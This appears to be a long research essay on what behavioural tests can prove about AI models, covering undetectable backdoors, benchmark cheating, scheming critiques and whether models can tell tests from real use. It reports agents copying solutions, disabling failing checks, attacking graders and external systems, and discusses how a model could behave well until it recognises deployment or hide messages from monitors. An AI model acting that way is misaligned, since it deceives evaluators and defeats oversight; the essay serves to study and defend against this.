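Unlike a cryptographic soundness bound, an equilibrium applies only to a model that has the stated aims, understands the rules and responds optimally. It therefore assumes a weaker adversary, and its assumptions are harder to check, as the change from u = 0.01 to u = −0.01 shows. The resulting error rates may also be far higher than cryptographers would accept, such as a misaligned assistant passing a test 37% of the time.

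The limit of 3.7 expected flaws is an exception because it doesn't depend on the model's motives. It is closer to a cryptographic bound, which assumes that some problem is hard to solve. Here the assumption is that the model can't recognise tests. Cryptographers have tested their hard problems for decades, whereas AI developers are still measuring how well models tell tests from real use.

An evaluator can also limit the adversary by ability instead of motive. The blog post *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* proposes a referee who rules out any strategy beyond the model's declared ability.

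The main advantage of the strategic view is that it produces advice about rules and incentives, which a list of what the model can access does not. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) applies this view to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In Graber's model, an agent gains from attacking only if it thinks it likely enough that the grader checks how it got its answer, so below a certain level of confidence no agent attacks. This fits investigators' finding that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about the scoring program or access to it.

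Graber's model suggests that evaluators should pay attention to what agents believe about the grader, as well as to the routes out of the test environment. OpenAI's grader only compared flags, and according to the model, agents who were confident of this would have had no reason to attack. But Graber had to revise the model several times to match the record, and the model covers only the several hundred agents that joined the attack. It doesn't explain how a few others made the discoveries that the attack depended on.

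## The case that behavioural tests cannot give worst-case guarantees

The limit of 3.7 expected flaws depends on the assumption that the model can't tell tests from real use. Several theorems describe what an evaluator can conclude without that assumption. Their proofs construct models that behave well in any test the evaluator could run and badly after release, so behavioural testing alone can't rule out the worst case. The theorems differ in what the evaluator is allowed to see, and some prove less than their papers' abstracts suggest.

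### Two models that give the same answers

Srivastava proves the simplest of these results, for an evaluator who draws her tests at random. Three numbers describe the situation:

- ε is the largest share of test inputs that can be triggers, the inputs on which the model misbehaves.
- δ is the smallest share of inputs after release that can be triggers.
- L is the difference between the average harm on a trigger and the average harm on any other input, on a scale from 0 to 1.

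The evaluator wants to estimate the average harm per input after release. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on trigger inputs.

1. One random test misses the triggers with probability at least 1 − ε, so m tests all miss them with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. If they all miss, the evaluator sees the same answers from either model and has to report the same estimate.
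3. The true values for the two models differ by at least δL, so any estimate is at least δL/2 away from one of them.
4. If a fair coin decides which model she gets, half the time it is the one that her estimate is far from. Her average error is then at least half of δL/2, or δL/4.

Together these steps give an average error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Since this is an average over the two models, her expected error is at least this large for one of them. A bound twice as large also holds, because step 4 counts only the error on the model that her estimate is further from, and the two errors add up to at least δL whatever she reports.

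Suppose one test input in 100,000 is a trigger, half the inputs after release are triggers, and each trigger does the maximum harm (L = 1). After 10,000 tests, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905, and the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The true harm is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the unsafe one, so an error of 0.11 is large.

The evaluator needs ln(20)/ε tests, or about 300,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger, and about 460,000 for a 99% chance. The same arithmetic lets 300 clean tasks rule out a failure rate of 1%, but in that case the evaluator drew her tasks from the uses she cared about. Here a clean record limits ε but not δ, because the two need not be related. If the triggers never appear in tests, ε is zero and the bound stays at δL/4 however many tests she runs.

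*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a similar count of the tests needed for the more modest aim of shifting belief towards safety by a factor of two. This takes 138 tests for a failure with a base rate of 1 in 100, and 138,629 if the base rate is 1 in 100,000. The 100,000-test budget the paper considers is too small for the rarer failure.

### When the evaluator chooses her questions

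Skilled testers don't draw questions at random. They follow up on suspicious answers, and Srivastava has a separate theorem for this case. It uses a random function that assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε are the triggers. They follow no pattern, so earlier answers give no hint about where to look next. Each question hits a trigger with probability ε, however the evaluator chooses it, and m questions find one with probability at most mε. Her expected error in the worst case is at least

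(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This formula has ε where the earlier one has δ, which makes the result far weaker. With the same numbers, the lower bound on the error is 0.000002 instead of 0.11. Triggers scattered at random over all inputs are, on average, as rare in use as in tests, so this unsafe model does almost no harm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a good red team can miss a large risk.

Some methods are better at finding rare behaviour than random sampling. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, score how severe each response is and use the scores to move towards prompts that produce worse ones. Their method tracks how unlikely those prompts are, so it can still estimate a probability. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models use extreme amounts of resources. But such a search needs intermediate degrees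 of bad behaviour to follow. Srivastava's unsafe model has none, because it answers exactly like the safe one except on questions that trigger the unsafe behaviour.

### A signal that the evaluator cannot produce

Triggers can be both hard to find and common in use only if someone or something supplies them after release. Srivastava's third result uses a trapdoor function f, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves if f(π) = x. In tests, both parts are random strings of n bits, so this happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. After release, someone who holds the secret computes a π that satisfies the condition for each x, so every input is a trigger. An efficient evaluator who sees only the model's answers can do only negligibly better than guessing at telling this model from a safe one.

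The theorem holds only if the evaluator can't compute f herself, as Srivastava acknowledges. Otherwise, she could pick any π and calculate f(π) to get a trigger. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an evaluator who can read f from the model's weights.

The trapdoor is unnecessary, however, against an evaluator without the weights. A model that misbehaves whenever its prompt contains a particular random 128-bit password is just as hard to catch. A million guesses would have about a 3 × 10⁻³³ chance of finding the password. Taylor and colleagues' password-locked models were a practical version of this.

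The result thus depends on a signal that appears in real use and that the evaluator can't produce. A saboteur who knows the password can send that signal. Without such an accomplice, the model would have to rely on some feature of ordinary use that no tester can imitate, and we can't use cryptography to determine whether one exists.

### What access to the weights adds

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a positive result for a white-box evaluator. She has a probe, a program that inspects the model and judges whether an input is a trigger. If the probe recognises a share α₁ of triggers and a share α₀ of other inputs, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. To estimate the harm to within ε_R, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, she needs

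m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

samples from tests and the same number from real use. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, this is about 62,000 of each.

The evaluator with the weights also gets samples from real use, which the black-box evaluator never sees. If she can measure the harm on each sample, she doesn't need the probe, because averaging the harm over about 740 of them gives the same accuracy with the same confidence, by a standard inequality that Srivastava uses in the proof. So although the weights appear to remove the barrier, the comparison is better evidence of the value of deployment data than of the value of weights. An evaluator can get such data from a limited release or from monitoring, but by then some users already have the model.

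The figure of 62,000 is also too low when triggers are rare. The method uses the test samples to learn how harmful the model is on triggers. If one test input in 100,000 is a trigger, more than half of all 62,000-input test sets will contain no triggers.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some networks, an evaluator with the weights but no deployment data can't find a backdoor by inspection. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output on inputs with a secret trigger. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells customers advice on which digits of the requested amount to change so that the program always approves the loan.

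They define "undetectable" with a game:

1. The challenger flips a coin and either trains a model honestly or trains one with a backdoor.
2. The inspector gets the model. In the black-box version she can only query it, and in the white-box version she gets its full description, including all weights.
3. She guesses which way the coin landed.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can tell a backdoored model from a clean one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Here the company that trained the model plants the backdoor, but the result also matters when the model itself is the adversary, because it limits what an inspector can learn from a finished model, however the hidden behaviour got there.

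In the black-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The altered classifier checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An inspector without the key can't find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so the two are equally accurate in every test she can run. Seeing some inputs with valid signatures doesn't help her make new ones. But she could find the signature check by reading the model's code.

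The white-box version covers only particular small networks, in which random numbers feed into a simple trained part. The dishonest company uses the prescribed training method and data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient inspector can detect the pattern, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

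Later papers found weaknesses in both white-box constructions. For one of them, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the inspector's advantage shrinks as the network grows, but too slowly to count as negligible. For the other, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as the backdoor does, so the backdoor is well hidden but gives its owner no real advantage.

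The backdoor is easy to build, and an attacker needs no special tools. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes building one with two standard Python libraries. Statistical tests on the weights and outputs found no difference from clean models. Some other test might still find the pattern, and only the hardness assumption gives us reason to think none would.

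### From small networks towards language models

Several groups have tried to extend white-box undetectability to more realistic networks, each with limitations. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) cover networks trained in any way, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The strong form they need is far too slow for practical use, and they call their constructions "purely theoretical".

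*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that puts backdoors into ordinary image classifiers after training. The attack changes some weights slightly and adds random noise to hide the changes. On a standard set of small photographs, it succeeded more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 over guessing.

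The proof, however, compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original. Eggen and colleagues object that honest training doesn't produce such noisy weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original under a mild condition, so a sound detector has to accept it. A platform could still reject every model with this kind of noise, even though some of them would be harmless.

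Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction in the network's internal activity that the network already uses to tell two classes of images apart, instead of planting a new pattern. The attack worked on two common types of image classifier and survived every defence they tried that left the model usable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no efficient inspector can detect it.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability for some deep networks, in which even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in detecting the backdoor. Anyone with the backdoor's key can take any input and produce a different one that the network treats as almost identical. Without the key, finding any such pair is infeasible under standard assumptions. When they tried three search algorithms on a single-layer network, the best pairs the algorithms found had outputs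 hundreds of millions of times further apart than those of the planted pair. The proof requires whole numbers as inputs, a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

None of these results covers a language model that a company has trained and released in the usual way, because such models aren't obfuscated and training changes their first layer too. Eggen and colleagues also discuss a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic circuits into a language model's weights. Even someone who has the weights can't efficiently find a trigger for the backdoor, but they may notice that the weights contain something unusual. It is still unknown whether a backdoor in an ordinary language model can be undetectable to someone who has its weights.

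*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses a different argument to conclude that no general procedure can decide whether an agent with external memory and tools is safe. A language model by itself performs a limited computation for each word, but with memory and tools it can in principle run any program. If memory and time are finite, deciding whether the agent is safe becomes intractable instead of impossible. Like other results of this kind, this one rules out a method that works for every agent but doesn't show that any particular agent is impossible to check. An evaluator who limits an agent's tools may have a much easier problem.

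### Does training produce such models?

All these theorems show that certain bad models exist, but they don't show that training would ever produce one. Srivastava concedes that the bounds "do not imply typical trained models exhibit latent conditioning", the paper's term for this dependence on triggers.

This objection matters because the tests in Srivastava's example barely change the odds, so the evaluator's conclusion depends almost entirely on what she believed about training beforehand. Suppose she believes that one model in 1,000 is like the unsafe one. After 10,000 clean tests, her estimate falls only to about one in 1,100, and the expected harm is about 0.0005. If she had started at 50%, she would end at about 48%, with an expected harm of 0.24.

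Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, provides some of the best evidence that there are limits on which backdoors training can produce. Most backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data, in which an attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. If a model trained on such examples also recognises new triggers, the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. So if a rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the model can't learn it from poisoned data either.

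Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the results, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Each model trained on 10,000 triggers and as many training examples as the defender had. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

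| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Backdoored model, new examples | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender, new examples | 85–93% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new examples. Against three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, the defender was about as accurate as the attacker.

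This is good evidence against the worry that ordinary training on examples could give a model a trigger with cryptographic protection. But a trigger can get past a behavioural test without such protection. Even the easy rule would go undetected if lists that satisfied it were rare enough in the evaluator's tests that she never tried one. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, and Srivastava's evaluator fails because she has too few of them.

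Access to the weights can help with this shortage. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers from the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight she needed roughly three times as many. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also started from a known bad response, which an evaluator often wouldn't have.

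Some triggers don't need an attacker to plant them, such as snow for the self-driving car mentioned earlier. In Srivastava's other example, a language model meets far more abusive users after release than in its tests. The passive bound applies in both cases without any cryptography. Training doesn't reliably remove such failures, because current methods improve average behaviour but give no good guarantees about the worst case (Hilton, 2024, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*).

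The doubt about training is therefore a strong objection to the trapdoor result but a weak one to the passive bound. It also matters whether anyone can use the hidden inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues' proof implies that even honestly trained networks of the type they study contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. But no efficient algorithm can find these pairs without the key, so they pose little danger.

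### Defence without finding the backdoor first

If an evaluator can't find a backdoor before release, she could check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as another game:

1. The attacker chooses a type of input and an original function, which stands for the clean model.
2. Chance picks the trigger from inputs of that type.
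3. The attacker writes a second function that differs from the original on the trigger but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The motivation is an analogy with deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can later act against its developers' wishes. A defender who recognises the trigger when it arrives can stop the system before it acts.

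The defender uses the suspect function to label small random samples of inputs, trains new functions on those samples, and has them vote on the input in question. Because the altered function rarely differs from the original, most samples contain no altered answers, so the new functions tend to vote for the original answer. If the suspect function's answer differs from the vote, the defender raises an alarm.

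A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. Big neural networks have a very large VC dimension, so for them the guarantee covers only extremely rare changes. An efficient defender also wins whenever an efficient program can learn functions of that kind from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, if strong obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists when the attacker may use any reasonably small circuit.

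Defence can also be faster than learning. A decision tree sorts inputs using a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree needs an unusually long series to treat one input differently without affecting many others. The defender only has to count the questions and reject inputs that need too many.

The game requires the trigger to be chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues write that inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. A deceptive model is not limited to a random trigger, so it could look for whatever sign of real use it recognises best. The Alignment Research Center, where they did this work, says in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that the strength of the analogy limits what the results show.

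### The UK AI Security Institute's open questions

AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a part of the institute's research agenda, treats backdoors as a model of systems that behave well in testing and cause harm under specific conditions later. It belongs to the Alignment Project, which The Alignment Project's *Information Theory and Cryptography* describes as a global fund of over £15 million with support from governments, companies and philanthropists. The agenda lists six questions about backdoors, and researchers have partial answers to some of them:

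- **Are there better definitions of defendability?** A useful one might let the attacker choose the trigger but restrict the attack in some other way.
- **When is defence possible?** Christiano and colleagues answer this for functions that a program can learn efficiently and for general circuits, but much lies between these cases. Kaneko adds that poisoned labels can't create a rule that is too hard to learn.
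- **Does further training remove backdoors?** Goldwasser and colleagues built a signature-based backdoor that survives it. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some classifiers but not reliably.
- **What else could work?** Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company used them. She could also add noise to each input to disrupt a trigger, but she has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are.
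- **Is there a natural kind of function that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently?** Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at circuits with few layers.
- **Can an attacker insert undetectable backdoors into networks with less special structure?** One of the 2022 constructions relied on the cosine function. Bogdanov and colleagues use a more common kind of deep network but still need the fixed random layer.

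The agenda also covers how much a model could hide in its own writing, because monitoring after release can fail if a model puts secret messages into ordinary text. AISI points out that strong methods for hiding messages usually need much deeper circuits than a language model has for each step. It is unclear whether a network could learn such circuits, or whether training would favour them. A proven limit on what a model can hide would help evaluators decide how far to trust its written reasoning.

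## The case that most evaluation failures are not attacks

The backdoor theorems concern models that someone built to defeat a test. Most evaluators have more ordinary problems: a task measures the wrong thing, a prompt leaves out a rule, or a researcher reads an intention into a program's output. Sceptics of the adversarial approach think these problems cause most wrong results. They add that hardening a test against an attacker can make it less realistic.

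### Tests that measure the wrong thing

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. For each run, they asked whether the benchmark offered a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the score then overstated the agent's ability. An AI model proposed the answers and had to cite the records that supported them. On 53 runs that people had labelled, the model found 29 of 38 cases of copying and raised two false alarms, so its counts are more likely too low than too high.

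The audits with complete coverage contain 352 runs with misleading scores, which Shao and colleagues sort by the kind of shortcut:

| Shortcut | Example from the study | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is public | The task comes from a published paper | 303 |
| The agent can see hidden files or settings | The agent's container holds the corrected code and the hidden tests | 36 |
| The test data follow a predictable pattern | A visible seed lets the agent recompute the "random" data | 7 |
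| The grading process is faulty | An empty submission gets full marks | 6 |
| Feedback reveals the answer | Error messages narrow down the hidden target | 0 |

A grader that no agent could fool would have prevented only six of these results. Even if better isolation had also prevented all 36 cases in the second row, 310 would remain.

Going by the study's totals, though, at least 252 of the 352 runs, and probably 331, came from a single benchmark, OpenAI's Frontier Science, which consists of scientific research tasks. In more than 60% of the passing runs on that benchmark, the agent had found the paper behind the task and copied its solution. Runs that closely followed the paper scored 0.85 on average, and the others scored 0.40. Looking up a paper is a normal part of research, but a copied solution is poor evidence that the agent could have worked out the answer, which is what the evaluator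 wanted to know.

An empty submission in WildClawBench is a clearer example of a failure without an attack. The agent had to summarise a book chapter, but it read the file and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's own check marked the submission as invalid, and the grader still gave it full marks. Faults can also lower scores. One task in AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, had inconsistent settings that could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

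Shao and colleagues report "exposures and reward hacking" in two thirds of AutoLab's tasks, but this figure counts every task that offers a shortcut, whether or not the agent took it. In one of these tasks, the expected results of a database operation were in a folder the agent could read, and the agent wrote a real solution without using them.

Work on secure grading supports the sceptics too. Most of the attacks that got past SplitBench exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, and Houlamy and colleagues trace these to 34 of the 180 converted tasks. One task asks for the number of tokens, or word pieces, in a dataset. The test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so one attacker submitted a file with every number below ten million. Better isolation would not fix that test. BenchShield's last condition is that passing work should be what the benchmark's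 authors wanted, and Zheng and colleagues likewise write that this "cannot be enforced structurally".

The false-pass game still covers these failures, because an agent can win it without trying to. An agent that does nothing belongs to every class of allowed agents, so a grader that always gives full marks to an empty file has a soundness error of 1. An evaluator can detect this with a single submission. Houlamy and colleagues routinely checked for it by requiring every converted task to reject a submission that changed nothing. Each task also had to give plausible wrong solutions the same verdict as the original grader. Their attackers also helped benchmark authors by exposing the weak tests in those 34 tasks.

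The game can't supply the specification φ, so someone has to decide what counts as doing the task. A proof about the wrong φ is of little use. BenchShield has authors write down questions of this kind, such as whether an agent inferred which customer records belong together or copied the labels, and reviewers then have to answer them. The sceptics are right about this. For the benchmarks in Shao and colleagues' audit, better-chosen tasks would probably remove more wrong results than better containers.

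### Rules that nobody stated

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of its own evaluations for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded by copying newer code in at least 0.1% of runs and by gaming the tests in at least 0.2%. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents attack servers through known security flaws, they succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs.

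In the cases CAISI describes, GPT-5 and o3 found published walkthroughs for Cybench puzzles and copied the flags. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 read newer versions of the code it had to fix, and o4-mini disabled a failing check instead of fixing the bug that made it fail. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a specific flaw. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, which was all the grader checked.

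Several of these cases look less like cheating when read alongside the instructions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up solutions and that the CVE-Bench prompt did not require agents to use the named flaw. The highest rate of "cheating" therefore occurred where nobody had stated the rule. Another CVE-Bench rule was too strict because it banned all outside information, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. CAISI also gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software, and learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators ran it offline.

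CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they will enforce, and no others. In its new CVE-Bench prompt, CAISI permits agents to inspect the source code, forbids them to look up exploits, and warns them that an attempt fails if it brings down the server in any other way.

The evaluator then has to check whether agents followed the rules. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using several AI models to review each transcript. Each reviewer gets a list of known tricks for the benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count, and the intended solution. It then rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports detections that average at least 5. People confirmed the successful cases by hand. The clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

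Clear rules are not enough to stop the behaviour. AISI's cyber tasks came with explicit rules, and every model it checked tried forbidden shortcuts anyway. Some of this may be honest misunderstanding. When AISI asked about the shortcuts, models described them as wrong less than half the time and often said they were allowed. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether the next step would be cheating, and then took it. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

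A misunderstanding can also distort a score as much as a deliberate trick can. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The estimate is 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR believes that a task's wording can affect how often models cheat, so a vague prompt can add to this uncertainty. Neither number necessarily reflects what the model can do without cheating, because it might have solved some of the tasks properly if no shortcut had been available.

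### Motives read into models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), whose twelve authors all worked at AISI, objects to how researchers talk about "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. It compares the field to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took this as a sign of real language. Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Until then, nobody had worked out how often an impressive combination of signs would turn up by chance.

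Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in well-known results about AI:

- In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied about being blind. The researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.
- One study of sandbagging told models to give wrong answers and found that they did. This fits the simpler explanation that models follow instructions.
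- A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as hacks, although a bad move can be unexpected too. Summerfield and colleagues do accept its main result for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.
- Some tests tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down. A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat.

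They recommend control conditions, statistics on how often a behaviour occurs, and more careful language. Some later work is closer to this standard. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) vary twelve features of a model's environment, six strategic and six non-strategic, and estimate how much each contributes to unsanctioned behaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for incidents outside the laboratory, concedes that many experiments may show only what models can do when prompted, not what they tend to do.

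Concealment may also be the wrong motive to worry about in current models. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly looking for the scoring program or for solutions, which looks more like chasing a score than hiding a plan. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts such systems with "classic schemers", whose aims require control of the whole world's resources. A reward-seeking model seeks only the reward for its current actions, so its copies generally don't share a goal, and many such systems would be satisfied with few resources. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative and still expects some of the same catastrophic risks. OpenAI's agents, for instance, helped each other through their message board, whether or not they shared a goal.

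The two motives are hard to tell apart from behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The two behaviours looked the same until the coin was somewhere else. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes its grader rewards and observe whether its behaviour changes too.

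A security game doesn't require settling any of this, because its guarantee applies equally to a schemer, a reward-seeker and a program that misread the prompt. Games also address one of Summerfield and colleagues' complaints, because the definition of advantage already includes a baseline, the comparison that the ape researchers neglected.

The criticism does count against economists' strategic models, whose predictions can reverse when the assumed aims change slightly. It also limits what an evaluator can conclude from losing a game. If an attacker can fool her grader, she learns that the grader is weak, but not how often ordinary models will exploit the weakness or why. She needs the controlled experiments to find that out and, when her budget is limited, to decide which weaknesses to fix first.

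### What a locked test leaves out

SplitBench gives some idea of which tasks a secure design excludes. Of the 202 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert, 22 failed, 14 of them because of the design. Five of the 14 need special privileges, four set a speed target, three require a running service, and two put their results outside the folders that SplitBench collects. All 14 come from Terminal-Bench, where they make up 16% of the tasks. A score on the converted version is therefore weaker evidence about running servers or writing fast code. The same limit would affect many tasks in which an agent operates a desktop or a browser, because their result is the state of a running system, not just a set of files.

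For the tasks that did convert, pass rates barely changed. In two rounds with two models, agents passed 73% of attempts in the original environments and 72% in SplitBench, a difference that chance easily explains. The one real loss was that SplitBench refused seven submissions because they contained symbolic links (files that point to other files), which two of the conversions should have accepted. The reported 98.7% agreement between the graders excludes these submissions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower it to 98.2%.

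Network access is a harder choice. In CAISI's logs, agents used the internet mainly to install software, and sometimes to read documentation or consult a public database of factored numbers for cryptography puzzles. A person doing the same work would have access to all of these. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline and to let agents in cyber tests install packages and visit a short list of approved sites. It presents this as a compromise that it will keep under review, since full access is the most realistic way to measure what some models can achieve.

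Making evaluations more realistic can harm people outside the test. To learn what models can do, AISI switches off some of their safety filters and lets them use the open internet during tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team discovered this through unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Evaluators who give models internet access therefore have to monitor outgoing traffic as well as scores.

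## Can a model tell a test from real use?

A conduct test is good evidence of how a released model will behave only if the model can't tell the test from real use, or doesn't act on the difference. Researchers usually report how often a model shows signs of recognising a test. That figure doesn't measure how often the model recognises real use, which can matter more.

### The distinguishing game

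The question has the same form as the two-message game for encryption:

1. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads it draws a random transcript from the conduct tests, and on tails it draws one from real use.
2. The model reads the transcript.
3. The model guesses "test" or "real".

Its advantage is

Pr[guesses "real" | real use] − Pr[guesses "real" | test],

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. This is twice the distance from 1/2 that cryptographers use in the encryption game.

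Studies often report accuracy instead. If half the transcripts come from tests and half from real use, an advantage of A corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + A)/2, so a model that is right 97% of the time has an advantage of 0.94. With other proportions, accuracy can be misleading. If 95% of the transcripts come from tests, a model that always outputs "test" is 95% accurate but has an advantage of 0.

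### Why a small advantage can be enough

Suppose 1% of real situations are unmistakably real and the other 99% look exactly like tests. A model's best strategy is then to label that 1% "real" and everything else "test". Its advantage is 0.01 and its accuracy is 50.5%, which is too close to blind guessing to detect in a study of 1,000 transcripts. Yet if the model misbehaves only in that 1%, it passes every test, however many the evaluator runs.

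Another model recognises 99% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, so its advantage is 0.99. If it misbehaves whenever it doesn't notice a test, it will do so in about ten of 1,000 tests. Its chance of a clean record is about 1 in 23,000, so the evaluator catches it but releases the other model.

The online essay *Deployment Awareness* concludes that evaluators should pay more attention to deployment awareness, a model's recognition that it is not in a test. Making tests more realistic removes signs that they are tests, but a model can still recognize real use from signs that tests lack. A misaligned model could exploit those signs by behaving well until it sees them. To do so, it has to expect them to appear after release, unless training has selected for the same caution without any planning.

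The essay also concedes that a strategic model would care about whether an action could backfire and how much it would gain, which isn't quite the same as whether it is in a test or real use. A released model under close monitoring has much the same reason to behave well as a model in a test. Conversely, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) warns that a model working with sensitive data might conclude that nobody is likely to log its actions. An evaluator worried about this could play the same game with monitored and unmonitored situations in place of tests and real use.

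### How well models recognise tests

In an experiment very close to this game, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real traffic or an evaluation (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They also searched the reasoning in the transcripts for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any thoughts about grading or oversight. The "simulated" transcripts start with a real conversation, but the model writes a new final reply.

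| Source of the transcripts | Called a test when asked | Remarks on an alignment test | Reasons about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

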